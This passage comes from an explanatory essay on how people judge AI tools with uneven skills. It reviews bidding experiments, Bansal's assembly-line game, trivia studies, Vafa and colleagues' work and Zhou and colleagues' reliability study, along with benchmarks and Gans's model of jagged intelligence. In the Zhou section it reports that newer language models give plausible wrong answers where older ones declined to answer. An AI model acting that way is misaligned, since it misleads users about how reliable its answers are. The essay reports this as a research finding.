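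In the second phase, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams: two easier, four of medium difficulty and two harder. They had to write the prompts themselves and won 50 cents each time the tool produced the right diagram. They saw no results until the end of the study, so they learned nothing more about the tool while bidding.

### Why the bidding method rewards honesty

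For each diagram, participants stated the most they would pay to use the tool, and the computer drew a random price. If their bid was at least as high as the price, they paid the price, not the bid, and used the tool. Otherwise they paid nothing and did not use it. Economists call this the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, after the researchers who published it in 1964. The money came from a fixed sum that every participant received.

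Suppose a participant thinks the tool has a 50% chance of success. They expect to win 25 cents on average, so using the tool is worth that much to them. If they bid 35 cents and the price is 30, they overpay by 5 cents. If they bid 15 cents and the price is 20, they miss a bargain. Bidding 25 cents avoids both mistakes at any price.

The same result follows from a short calculation. If using the tool is worth v to the bidder and every price from 0 to M is equally likely, a bid of b produces an average gain of

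(vb − b²/2) / M

The average gain is largest when b = v. Any other bid reduces it by (b − v)² / 2M. If prices run up to 50 cents, bidding 10 cents too high or too low costs one cent on average, and being off by 5 cents costs a quarter of a cent. Participants therefore had a reason to bid honestly but little reason to bid precisely.

Researchers use bids because participants can give any rating without losing money. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), which used the method to value AI-generated text, describes surveys as good at measuring attitudes but poor at predicting behaviour. Bids can also be inaccurate. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott (2014) gave people a card exchangeable for $2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. Only 16.7% of participants came within 5 cents of the honest answer, $2. Cason and Plott concluded that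 some participants had misunderstood the rules, apparently believing that they would receive the price they named.

In *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, Drichoutis and Nayga (2020) found no sign of that misunderstanding among students in Athens. But students who had to remember six letters while naming a price answered more randomly than those who had to remember one letter. Random answers make a real difference between groups harder to detect.

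The method is more dependable for comparisons. In *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, Späth (2023) gave 150 people an object worth either 60 or 30 points. People asked for clearly more for the more valuable object, on average 73 points compared with 54. Both figures were too high, and the 19-point gap between them was smaller than the true gap of 30.

Better instructions may help people bid accurately. *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020) argues that people do so when researchers explain the method carefully, and its participants had to pass a quiz on how to bid before starting. *PRISM-X* (2026), in which people bid for subscriptions to AI assistants, included two comprehension checks. Anthis and colleagues gave a brief tutorial, and no participant reported being confused afterwards, although people who misunderstand the rules may not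 realise it.

### The bids

Bids fell as the number of errors rose. The table compares the bids with what a risk-neutral person would honestly bid if they expected the tool to keep the success rate they had just seen.

| Errors in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Honest bid at that rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | 70% | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | 50% | $0.25 | $0.21 |

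Four additional errors should have lowered the bid by 20 cents but lowered it by only 6. Participants may have doubted that they could write good prompts, or relied partly on their existing opinions of AI. The bidding method may also have narrowed the differences, as it did in Späth's experiment.

Participants who saw easy errors bid an average of $0.23, and those who saw hard errors bid $0.25. The reported difference, which is $0.01 rather than $0.02 because of rounding, was not significant (p = .161). The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only a difference in the predicted direction.

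Anthis and colleagues also predicted that difficulty would matter more when participants saw several errors, but the results did not support this. The difference in willingness to pay between easy and hard errors was about two cents after one error and one cent after three or five.

The researchers then tested whether easy errors were at least as harmful as two additional hard errors, allowing for a shortfall of up to five cents. Three easy errors passed this test against five hard ones (p = .016), while one easy error narrowly failed it against three hard ones (p = .050). Passing is weak evidence that easiness matters, because two additional errors lowered bids by only two or three cents. The groups should therefore have been within five cents of each other even if it made no difference which diagrams failed.

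### The size of effect the experiment could miss

The researchers chose a sample large enough to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five cents, which is nearly as large as the six-cent drop between one error and five. An effect of easiness could be much smaller and still matter.

The standard error of the difference in willingness to pay between easy and hard errors was about one cent. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly one cent in the unexpected direction, with easy errors slightly less harmful than hard ones, to three cents in the predicted direction. A three-cent difference would be about as large as the effect of two additional errors. The experiment therefore rules out a very large penalty for easy errors, but not a moderate one.

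With this standard error, the experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true difference of one cent, and a little under a two-in-three chance of detecting one of two cents. To have an 80% chance, a similar experiment would need roughly 900 participants for a two-cent difference and 3,600 for a one-cent difference.

### A change in opinion without a clear change in bids

Before and after the tasks, participants rated their agreement with four statements about how useful AI is to them, such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Easy errors lowered these ratings by 0.09 points more than hard errors did (p = .036). Anthis and colleagues suggest that easy errors may affect what people believe about a tool without changing what they will pay for it.

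The evidence for that contrast is weak. A two-sided test of the ratings would give a p-value of about .07. The ratings and the bids both moved in the predicted direction, and finding a significant result for only one of them does not show that they differ. The statements were also about AI in general, so they did not measure how accurate participants thought this tool was.

Other evidence also suggests that people can be disappointed by an AI and keep using it. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), errors did not significantly change use among people who felt that AI had increased their control over their lives. One user, Rhonda, had to make a presentation for investors herself after her chatbot failed. She kept using it because it had helped her in more important ways, including leaving a religious cult. But people who still use AI are easier to find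 for such a study than people who gave up on it, and participants in the diagram experiment had no such history with the tool.

### People who rarely read or watch anything about AI

In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues divided participants by how often they read or watched AI-related material, including films, news and research papers. Among those who did so rarely or never, people who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than people who saw five hard ones. The published statistics imply a gap of roughly ten cents. The other participants showed no such gap.

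This could mean that people with less firm expectations of AI are more easily put off by easy errors. That would help explain why the mathematics experiment found an effect, since most of the people who judged ChatGPT had never used such a system. But reading about AI is not the same as using it, and the researchers could have divided the sample by other questions they had about AI use.

The reported precision is also hard to explain. In the group that saw five easy errors, the comparison between people who rarely followed AI and those who frequently did had a standard error of about one cent. That group had only about 100 people, yet the comparison of easy and hard errors across all 577 participants had about the same standard error.

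One possible explanation is that the analysis counted each person's eight bids as independent evidence. If people tended to bid similar amounts each time, this would make the result look much stronger than it was. In the extreme case, where everyone made the same bid eight times, the test statistic for the ten-cent gap would fall from 5.3 to about 1.9, which would not be statistically significant after correcting for the dozens of comparisons in this analysis. The researchers did make that correction, but it does not account for similarity among each person's bids.

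### Whether the diagrams differed enough in difficulty

Anthis and colleagues defined difficulty by the diagram's complexity, reasoning that people can create a simple diagram more quickly. They did not measure how often people fail to draw each diagram. Most adults could probably draw seven boxes with a fork if they had a sketch to copy, so even the "hard" errors may have looked like failures at an easy task. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, most people failed the hardest problems.

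The simplest diagrams may not have seemed trivial either, because participants had to produce them by writing a prompt. The researchers asked how many attempts each of the eight new diagrams would take, and the estimates generally rose with complexity. Participants did see a difference between the diagrams, but their estimates reflect how hard they thought it was to instruct the tool. Someone who expects to need several attempts may not be surprised when another person's prompt fails.

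The contrast between easy and hard failures also shrank as the number of errors grew. With one error, the tool failed either on a chain of three boxes or on the most complicated seven-box diagram. With five errors, it failed on either the easier or the harder half of the ten diagrams, so the easy failures went up to a chain of five boxes and the hard ones started at a five-box diagram with a complication. This may be one reason difficulty did not matter more when there were more errors.

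### Successes on hard diagrams

Participants who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones. Under the ability model, success on a hard task is good evidence of ability, so it should offset the damage from failure on an easy one.

In the simplified formula used earlier for the mathematics experiment, the two cancel exactly. Suppose an observer again thinks that an AI is equally likely to have high or low ability, and sees it attempt one easy task and one hard one. The chance that it has high ability is 39% whether it fails the easy task and solves the hard one or does the reverse. For a given set of tasks, only the number of successes affects the observer's estimate of ability, however much the observer projects human difficulty onto the AI.

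A version of the formula that allows for lucky guesses would still penalise the easy failure more. That adjustment makes sense for multiple-choice mathematics, but a tool is very unlikely to produce the right diagram by luck.

The lack of a clear difference is therefore compatible with the results of the mathematics experiment, where people saw only one answer, and the delegation experiment, where they also saw many successes on hard tasks. The 2006 experiments are harder to compare because participants may not have known when the aid was right on difficult trials.

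### What an average bid can hide

The main analysis averaged each participant's bids over all eight diagrams. People who learned which diagrams the tool failed on should have bid less on those and more on the others, and these changes could cancel out in the average. The table shows honest bids for three imaginary participants who have each seen five errors.

| What the participant concludes | Easier diagrams (2) | Middling diagrams (4) | Harder diagrams (2) | Average bid |
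|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool fails on simple diagrams | $0.05 | $0.25 | $0.45 | $0.25 |
| The tool fails on complex diagrams | $0.45 | $0.25 | $0.05 | $0.25 |
| The tool fails half the time | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

All three bid the same on average, although the first two would use the tool in opposite ways. The average also cannot show whether distrust spread from easy diagrams to hard ones, which was the most important result in 2006. Testing that requires comparing bids on the hard diagrams alone. Other researchers could do this with the data and code that Anthis and colleagues have published, although each participant bid on only two of the harder diagrams.

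Participants had a good chance of learning the pattern because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, which grouped the errors at the start or the end. The researchers chose this ordering to make patterns easier to detect. Participants' guesses about each attempt in the first phase could show how quickly they learned the pattern.

### Alignment and clarity

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing two properties of an uneven skill profile. Alignment is how well the tool's strengths and weaknesses match what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can and cannot do. They propose that reliance depends on clarity and on how well the user expects the tool to perform. Alignment helps people gain clarity from fewer examples, but they can also gain it through experience or because the pattern is obvious.

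Nobody is confused that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation, because that is what people expect of a calculator. People may expect a conversational AI to be more like a person. If so, failing on easy tasks would violate their expectations.

In the diagram experiment, errors on easy tasks matched people's expectations less well than errors on hard tasks, but the two patterns were about equally easy to see. This could explain why the two groups made similar bids, if how easily people can see a pattern matters more than how well it matches their expectations. However, the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the experiment neither varied nor measured how easy the patterns were to see.

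Their original prediction also assumed that people who dislike risk would bid less if easy errors left them unsure of the tool's success rate. For a single bet, a dislike of risk alone would not have this effect, because a tool that is equally likely to have a 30% or a 70% success rate wins as often as one known to succeed half the time. The uncertainty would lower bids only if people also dislike not knowing the odds.

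Clarity is more useful for deciding which tasks to give the tool. In the table above, if every price up to 50 cents is equally likely, a participant who correctly learned either pattern would gain an average of 8.25 cents per diagram, compared with 6.25 cents for one who knew only that the tool fails half the time. Both would bid the same amount on average, so average bids are a poor measure of clarity.

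Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes a similar problem. People deciding whether to adopt an AI system need to know how reliable it is on their own task, but they usually see only general signs of its quality. The percentage in the experiment's summary was one such sign, while the ten diagrams also showed where the errors fell. Few users see such an orderly set of examples outside an experiment. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring the uneven skill profiles of AI models, which could give users some of this information directly.

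Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up that would vary how noticeable the error pattern is, as well as whether the errors fall on easy or hard diagrams. For some participants, errors would occur at random or depend on an inconspicuous feature, such as unusual characters in the labels. Others might be told explicitly where the tool fails. The researchers expect an unclear pattern to reduce reliance more than a clear pattern that contradicts expectations. To test this properly, they would need to report bids separately for diagrams where the tool tends to fail and diagrams where it tends to succeed.

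## Whether users learn where a system fails

People can learn where a system fails if its errors follow a simple rule and they find out the result of each decision. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) with an online game in which workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers could accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while computing earned nothing.

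With these payments, accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right, because an 80% chance of winning 4 cents exactly offsets a 20% chance of losing 16 cents. To earn much, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

### A rule about small circles

The objects differed in features such as size, colour and shape, and Marvin's errors depended on those features. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. The game set the definition of a defect at random, and workers were not supposed to learn it, so their own skill at judging objects did not matter. The game therefore tests whether people can learn a pattern of errors, separately from how an error on an easy task affects their opinion of a system.

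Workers' choices improved with practice, but even a simple rule took time to learn. One worker's Marvin failed on small circles. She first learned to reject its advice on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before she worked out that colour did not matter.

Workers did worse when the system made errors on two combinations of features, such as red squares and small circles, instead of one. They also did worse when the objects had more visible features, probably because there were more possible rules to consider.

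Bansal and colleagues also made the errors less consistent. The table shows the four versions they compared and the average gain or loss, calculated from each version's error rates, for a worker who accepts Marvin's advice.

| Error rate on objects that fit the rule | Error rate on other objects | Accepting on objects that fit the rule | Accepting on other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
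| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

The share of workers making the best choice rose towards 100% when Marvin made errors only on objects that fit the rule, although the rule was harder to learn when those errors were less consistent. The share stayed close to 50% when Marvin also made occasional errors on other objects.

Scattered errors make a rule harder to see and less valuable to know. In the last version, a worker who knew the rule perfectly would gain only 1 cent on average by accepting Marvin's advice on the other objects instead of computing every answer. Some workers may have stopped accepting the advice because they had little to gain from it, not because they were confused.

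A less accurate system can be more useful if its errors are predictable. Suppose one AI is right 90% of the time and makes random errors, while another is right 85% of the time and always fails on the same recognisable kind of object. Under the game's payments, a worker who accepts all of the first AI's advice earns an average of 2 cents per object. A worker who has learned when the second AI fails accepts its advice only on the other 85% of objects, and averages 3.4 cents across all objects. Before learning this, the worker would average only 1 cent by accepting everything, so the second AI's advantage depends on how quickly people learn.

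The experiment probably overstates how easily users learn where a system fails. Each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying. Some of the workers they removed may have tried and failed to find the rule.

### Learning which subjects an AI is good at

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of another player, which was an AI for half the workers and a person for the rest. Two-thirds of the workers then saw both true scores. Workers earned a bonus for accurate estimates of the other player's score.

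The researchers chose language models whose scores in each subject were similar to those of real people, and included both strong and weak players. Any difference in how workers judged the AI and the person therefore came mostly from the workers' expectations, not from how the players performed.

Workers who received no feedback thought the AI had scored an average of 3.0 points more than they had, out of 12. They thought another person had scored only 0.8 points more. Feedback changed the estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, workers still rated a strong AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally strong person. They also thought the weak players were about as good as themselves, although these players scored about three points below the average worker. This was partly because feedback did little to correct workers' estimates of their own scores.

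Kelly and colleagues then tested how well two versions of the ability model predicted the estimates that workers gave for their last four sets. The first version assumed that workers credited the other player with a single ability, and the second assumed a separate ability for each subject.

The model with four separate abilities predicted workers' estimates better than the model with a single ability, so workers did learn something about the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But the improvement was small. The published statistics imply that the single-ability model typically gave a 16% chance to the exact score a worker would name, compared with 18% for the four-ability model. Picking at random from the 13 possible scores would give 8%.

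Workers also expected the AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. When they saw a weak AI's first results, they lowered their expectations by a similar amount in all four subjects. On average, they had already underestimated it in mathematics and video games, so its poor results in other subjects made those estimates less accurate. By the final round, their estimates differed between subjects, but still by less than the AI's true scores did. The workers held a milder version of the belief in a single ability that leads to all-or-nothing adoption in Dreyfuss and Raux's model.

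Some of this caution was reasonable. Before the last set in each subject, workers had seen the AI's scores on only 36 questions in that subject. An estimate based on 36 questions is typically off by about 8 percentage points, so a careful worker would give some weight to the AI's overall average. The small sample does not explain why workers linked the AI's abilities to each other more closely than a person's, since they saw the same amount of evidence about both.

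The results also suggest that people project their own difficulties onto an AI less than onto another person. When workers without feedback thought they had done badly on a set, they expected another person to do worse on it too, but they predicted similar scores for the AI whether they thought they had done well or badly. For these workers, though, a model in which the AI's difficulties matched the worker's fitted slightly better than one in which the two were unrelated. Among workers with feedback, the second model fitted better. People may therefore project at first and stop as they learn, although the differences in fit were small.

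The feedback gave only a score for each set, so workers could learn that the AI was weak at art history but not which kinds of questions it got wrong. They also never had to decide whether to use the AI.

### What people conclude from one answer

People who use a chatbot usually guess what else it can do from the few answers they have seen, since they rarely see its score in each subject. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such guesses. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 existing tests of language models and covered school subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles.

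In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would, and concentrated on those. They then tested BERT on new pairs. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. For random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their beliefs after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

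This could be consistent with the trivia experiment, where workers expected an AI's abilities to be closely linked. One answer is much weaker evidence than a score out of 12, so even someone who thinks two abilities are related could reasonably ignore it.

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how these guesses can make a more capable model less reliable in practice. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who recognises the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user may assume the second model can do all of mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it gets a third of them wrong.

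They found similar failures in Llama-2, a language model from Meta. After people saw it calculate an economic quantity correctly, they expected more of it on a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. It also kept track of the players' positions in one question about a football match but failed on another with very similar wording. A user would struggle to find a visible cue that distinguishes the two questions.

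To compare eight language models, the researchers used BERT to predict how confident people would be in each model's answers. They scored each prediction with this formula:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The value y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and b is people's predicted confidence in it. Trusting a wrong answer is weighted as α times as bad as rejecting a right one. A user with a given α should use the model only when their confidence is at least α / (1 + α), so α = 1 gives a threshold of 50% and α = 99 gives 99%. The researchers then scaled the average scores to run from 0 to 1.

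| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2, largest version | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2, smallest version | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca, a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best at thresholds of 50% and 90% but worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. A model that answers more questions correctly gives people more reason to trust it, including on questions it will get wrong.

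The reversal reflects a small difference in people's confidence. At a 99% threshold, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, so the score depends almost entirely on people's confidence in wrong answers. That confidence was a little over 60% for every model, and only one or two percentage points higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. Making fewer mistakes also barely improves GPT-4's score at that threshold. The figures come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and from BERT's predictions of what people would believe, not from people deciding when to use a model.

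These results were published in 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. People's guesses may have changed too, which is why Vafa and colleagues recommend collecting new examples over time. The arithmetic and calculus example does not depend on any particular model, but new data is needed to tell whether current systems create the same false confidence.

### When an update moves the errors

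A user who has learned where a system fails may have to start again after an update. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) tested this in the assembly-line game. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and some workers later received a more accurate version. When the update kept the same pattern of errors, workers and Marvin did better together. When it introduced a new pattern, they did worse than with no update.

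Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the new version's accuracy on the cases the old version got right. An invented example shows how a more accurate but incompatible update can do harm. A user faces 100 cases, ten each of ten kinds, with the same payments as in *Beyond Accuracy*. The old version fails on every case of kinds A and B, and the user has learned to compute those answers themselves. The table shows what the user earns.

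| Version | Fails on | Accuracy | Compatibility | Earnings with old habits | Earnings after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | A and B | 80% | – | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| Compatible update | B | 90% | 100% | $3.20 | $3.60 |
| Incompatible update | C | 90% | 87.5% | $1.20 | $3.60 |

After the incompatible update, the user keeps computing kinds A and B, which the system can now handle, and accepts ten wrong answers on kind C. This costs the user $2 per 100 cases compared with no update. Once the user has relearned where the system fails, they gain 40 cents per 100 cases instead. A user who takes 100 cases to notice the change would need another 500 to recover the loss. An incompatible update may be worthwhile if the new version stays in use long enough, but frequent updates could leave users permanently worse off.

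A less obvious problem with the compatible update is that users earn nothing extra until they try the system on kind A again, and someone who always computes those cases themselves has no reason to try. Telling users what has changed would help with both updates.

Developers can also train a new version to avoid mistakes that the old version did not make. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* simulated this for three high-stakes uses and found that developers could choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility with the old version. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes the method as adding a penalty for these new mistakes. It tries to improve the trade-off by adapting the penalty to each user, but the benefit varied widely between the groups of users it tested.

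### Whether easy errors form a learnable pattern

If an AI failed on every easy case and no hard ones, the pattern would be very learnable because it would have one condition and no exceptions. Users would only have to recognise which cases are easy. This can be hard, as Spitzer and colleagues cite research on delegation in which people's sense of a task's difficulty differed from its actual difficulty. But people can usually tell when a case is very easy for them.

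Real systems may fail less predictably. The 2023 version of ChatGPT made mathematics errors that users could hardly have predicted from how hard they found a problem. They might still have learned to predict the errors from something else, such as a problem's topic or wording.

Users take much longer to learn where a system fails if its errors are inconsistent. Suppose an AI fails on 10% of cases overall. If it fails every time it has to count letters, two failures in a row are convincing evidence that it fails unusually often at this task, because a 10% failure rate would produce them only 1% of the time. If it fails at counting letters 30% of the time, a user would need to check roughly 25 such cases to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If only one case in 20 involves counting letters, the user would have to work through about 500 cases, and an update could change the pattern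 first.

This supports Anthis and colleagues' emphasis on clarity, although neither the assembly-line game nor the trivia experiment compared errors on easy tasks with errors on hard ones.

Users can spot errors on easy tasks without help, which makes it easier to learn where a system fails. After a detector has missed a few soldiers in plain view, its users can start checking open ground themselves. But to keep using the detector for camouflaged soldiers, they need to know that it finds those reliably, and they cannot check this by looking. Participants in the delegation experiment had feedback on the hard problems, and most kept using the AI for them. Without such feedback, users could learn exactly which easy cases a system fails on and still have no good reason to trust it with the hard ones.

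## AI systems that solve hard problems and fail easy ones

Developers have replaced the AI systems used in the mathematics, trivia and delegation experiments, and have fixed many of the failures that made such systems look strange. The importance of errors on easy tasks today depends partly on how often current systems make them. It also depends on whether fixing them is the best use of developers' time, since users can correct many of them without help.

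### Errors at every level of difficulty

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a range of questions whose answers users could safely leave unchecked. They tested 32 language models from 2020 to 2023, including GPT-4, on five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling words, naming the largest city near a given place, answering science questions, and transforming text, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order.

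To put these tasks on one scale, the researchers asked people how likely an average person would be to fail each one. For most tasks, they then matched the answers to a measurable feature, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. The scale runs from 0 to 100 and gives the percentage of failures people expect. For example, unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35.

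The researchers asked the models each question in 15 different wordings. They sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where avoidant means that the model gave no real answer.

The models did worse on tasks that people find harder, whereas in the mathematics experiment ChatGPT failed about a fifth of school problems at every level. The results may differ because Zhou and colleagues' tasks, which ran from one-digit sums to 100-digit ones, covered a much wider range of difficulty than a set of school tests. A wider range makes a relationship between difficulty and errors easier to detect.

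The models still made errors on the easiest questions. None of Meta's LLaMA models reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

Users could not safely rely on the models for hard questions either. The models could have protected users by declining questions they were likely to get wrong, but as questions got harder, their error rate usually rose faster than the rate at which they declined to answer. Newer models declined fewer questions than older ones and gave plausible wrong answers instead. Zhou and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this happened because developers trained models on harder material and penalised hesitant answers.

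In a second study, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. The only questions on which they accepted few wrong answers were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check once someone has proposed a word. They often accepted wrong answers to harder questions, even though they could tell the questions were hard.

Some of the errors at the bottom of the scale may not have been on questions that people find easy. The scale measures expected failure, and most of the people who set it were not experts. All three published examples of the city questions score above 90, so even the easiest questions in that set may have been hard for most people. The addition and anagram results are better evidence of errors on easy questions, because those sets contain questions that almost anyone could answer.

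### What newer models still get wrong

Zhou and colleagues left out models that use external tools or elaborate reasoning, which are now common. Some older failures have since disappeared. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* revisited a sentence comprehension test on which earlier researchers had found that people did better than language models. Two newer reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, made no errors on it. People did reasonably well only when they could reread the sentences, and otherwise did worse than several models. The earlier result therefore depended partly on the conditions in which people were tested.

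Scores have also risen quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments in which the player must work out what to do without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI score was 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

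The September score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. The foundation considers the standard harness the fair way to compare models. For users, though, the two scores show that a model's apparent weakness can depend heavily on the software around it.

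ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a large gap between people and AI existed in early 2026 and that much of it closed within six months. It is weaker evidence about errors on easy tasks in everyday use, because few users ask an AI to play unfamiliar games, and puzzles that people can solve are not always easy for them.

Results from professional exams suggest that the questions people find hard still only partly match those that are hard for AI models. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compared how hard more than 3,000 questions in each of two exams were for students and for AI models. The correlations were 0.32 and 0.33, so questions that were harder for students tended to be harder for the models too, but with many exceptions. If the models got most questions right, that would also have lowered the correlations, because there would be few errors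 to compare.

These results suggest that particular failures on easy tasks often disappear quickly, but that the tasks AI systems fail still do not fully match the ones people find hard. The results do not show how often systems fail easy tasks in ordinary use. Measuring that would require an analysis like Zhou and colleagues' on current systems, with their tools switched on and questions drawn from real requests.

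### Why unevenness can survive improvement

Gans built a mathematical model of how an AI system can improve everywhere and still perform unevenly. He places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer drifts randomly along the line, so the further apart two tasks are, the less the answer to one helps predict the answer to the other.

The AI has the correct answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between from the nearest point on each side. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is

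σ² = d(X − d) / X

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle. A user who relies on the AI gains

U = 1 − σ² / q

Not using the AI gives a gain of 0. The value q is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to check, and low when they do a lot of harm.

Suppose the line has one gap of length 2 and one of length 8. The average gap is 5, but 80% of tasks fall in the longer one, so the gap around a task is 6.8 long on average. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Doubling the number of known points cuts the gaps to 1 and 4, which halves the average error, but 80% of tasks still fall in the longer gaps.

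The table applies the formulas to this example with q = 1. It compares a user who relies on the AI for every task with one who can see how reliable it is on each task and uses it only when the expected gain is positive.

| Gap lengths | Average gain from using the AI on every task | Average gain from using it selectively | Share of tasks given to the AI selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | −0.13 | 0.24 | 43% |
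| 1 and 4 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 100% |

With the longer gaps, a user who cannot tell good answers from bad ones should reject the AI, even though it would help with almost half of their tasks. In general, if known points fall at random with average density λ, such a user should adopt the AI only if q is at least 1/(3λ). Information about where the AI is reliable is most valuable below this threshold and matters less as the AI improves.

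The inspection paradox makes a benchmark misleading only if the benchmark gives short and long gaps equal weight. A test that sampled tasks as users encounter them would show the true average. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, applies the idea to organisations. A benchmark understates an organisation's losses when the system is worst at the tasks the organisation does most. If a system is right on 98% of one kind of task and 80% of another, it scores 89% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but is right only 83.6% of the time in an organisation where the second kind makes up 80% of the work.

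The model does not include human difficulty, so it cannot predict whether the gaps will fall on easy tasks. But it implies that an error harms a user less on tasks they can check easily, because q is higher for those tasks. This calculation leaves out any effect of the error on the user's willingness to rely on the AI for other tasks.

Gaps in training may be only part of the explanation. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a network trained to sort boards into categories that depended partly on a sum. The sum could be recovered from the network's internal state on 97–98% of boards, yet the network often misclassified boards whose sum was close to a boundary between categories. Some differences in performance appeared even when the training data were identical. The study covered one network on an artificial task, but its results suggest that adding examples will not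 remove every error on easy tasks.

### Measuring an uneven skill profile

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing an AI with people on a range of skills. For each skill, they take the difference between the AI's score and the human average and divide it by the standard deviation of human scores. They limit very large values so that one superhuman skill cannot dominate. These numbers form the system's "jaggedness profile", and the standard deviation across them is its "jaggedness index".

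An index of 0 means the system is equally far above or below the human average at everything. Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two of Google's Gemini models, using a mathematics competition and ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics, relative to people | Visual puzzles, relative to people | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
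| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |

The older model solved 41% of the puzzles and the newer one solved 75%, compared with a human average of 64%. The ARC Prize Foundation has since reported a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5, so developers have largely removed this weakness too.

The index is a poor measure of easy errors. Gemini 3 Pro has an index of 0.91, although it beat the human average on both tasks. The profile can also miss easy errors within a skill. If a system were far better than most people at arithmetic overall but got a few simple sums wrong, the profile would show only a strength. To find such errors, a developer would have to report results separately for questions people find easy and questions they find hard, as Zhou and colleagues did.

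Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing the measured profile with the strengths and weaknesses that users perceive. The two could differ because users write poor prompts or because the benchmarks don't resemble the users' work. Errors on easy tasks could be another reason, since users notice them more often than other errors.

### Removing 20 errors per 1,000 requests

If errors on easy tasks make people reject a useful system, developers might benefit from fixing those errors first. The target-detection and mathematics experiments support this idea, but the diagram experiment leaves it in doubt. These experiments compared different patterns of errors, and none followed users while a developer removed the errors on easy tasks.

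In an invented example, a system receives 600 easy requests and 400 hard ones, and makes 20 errors on the easy requests and 60 on the hard ones. Its developer has time to remove either the 20 errors on easy requests or 20 of the errors on hard ones.

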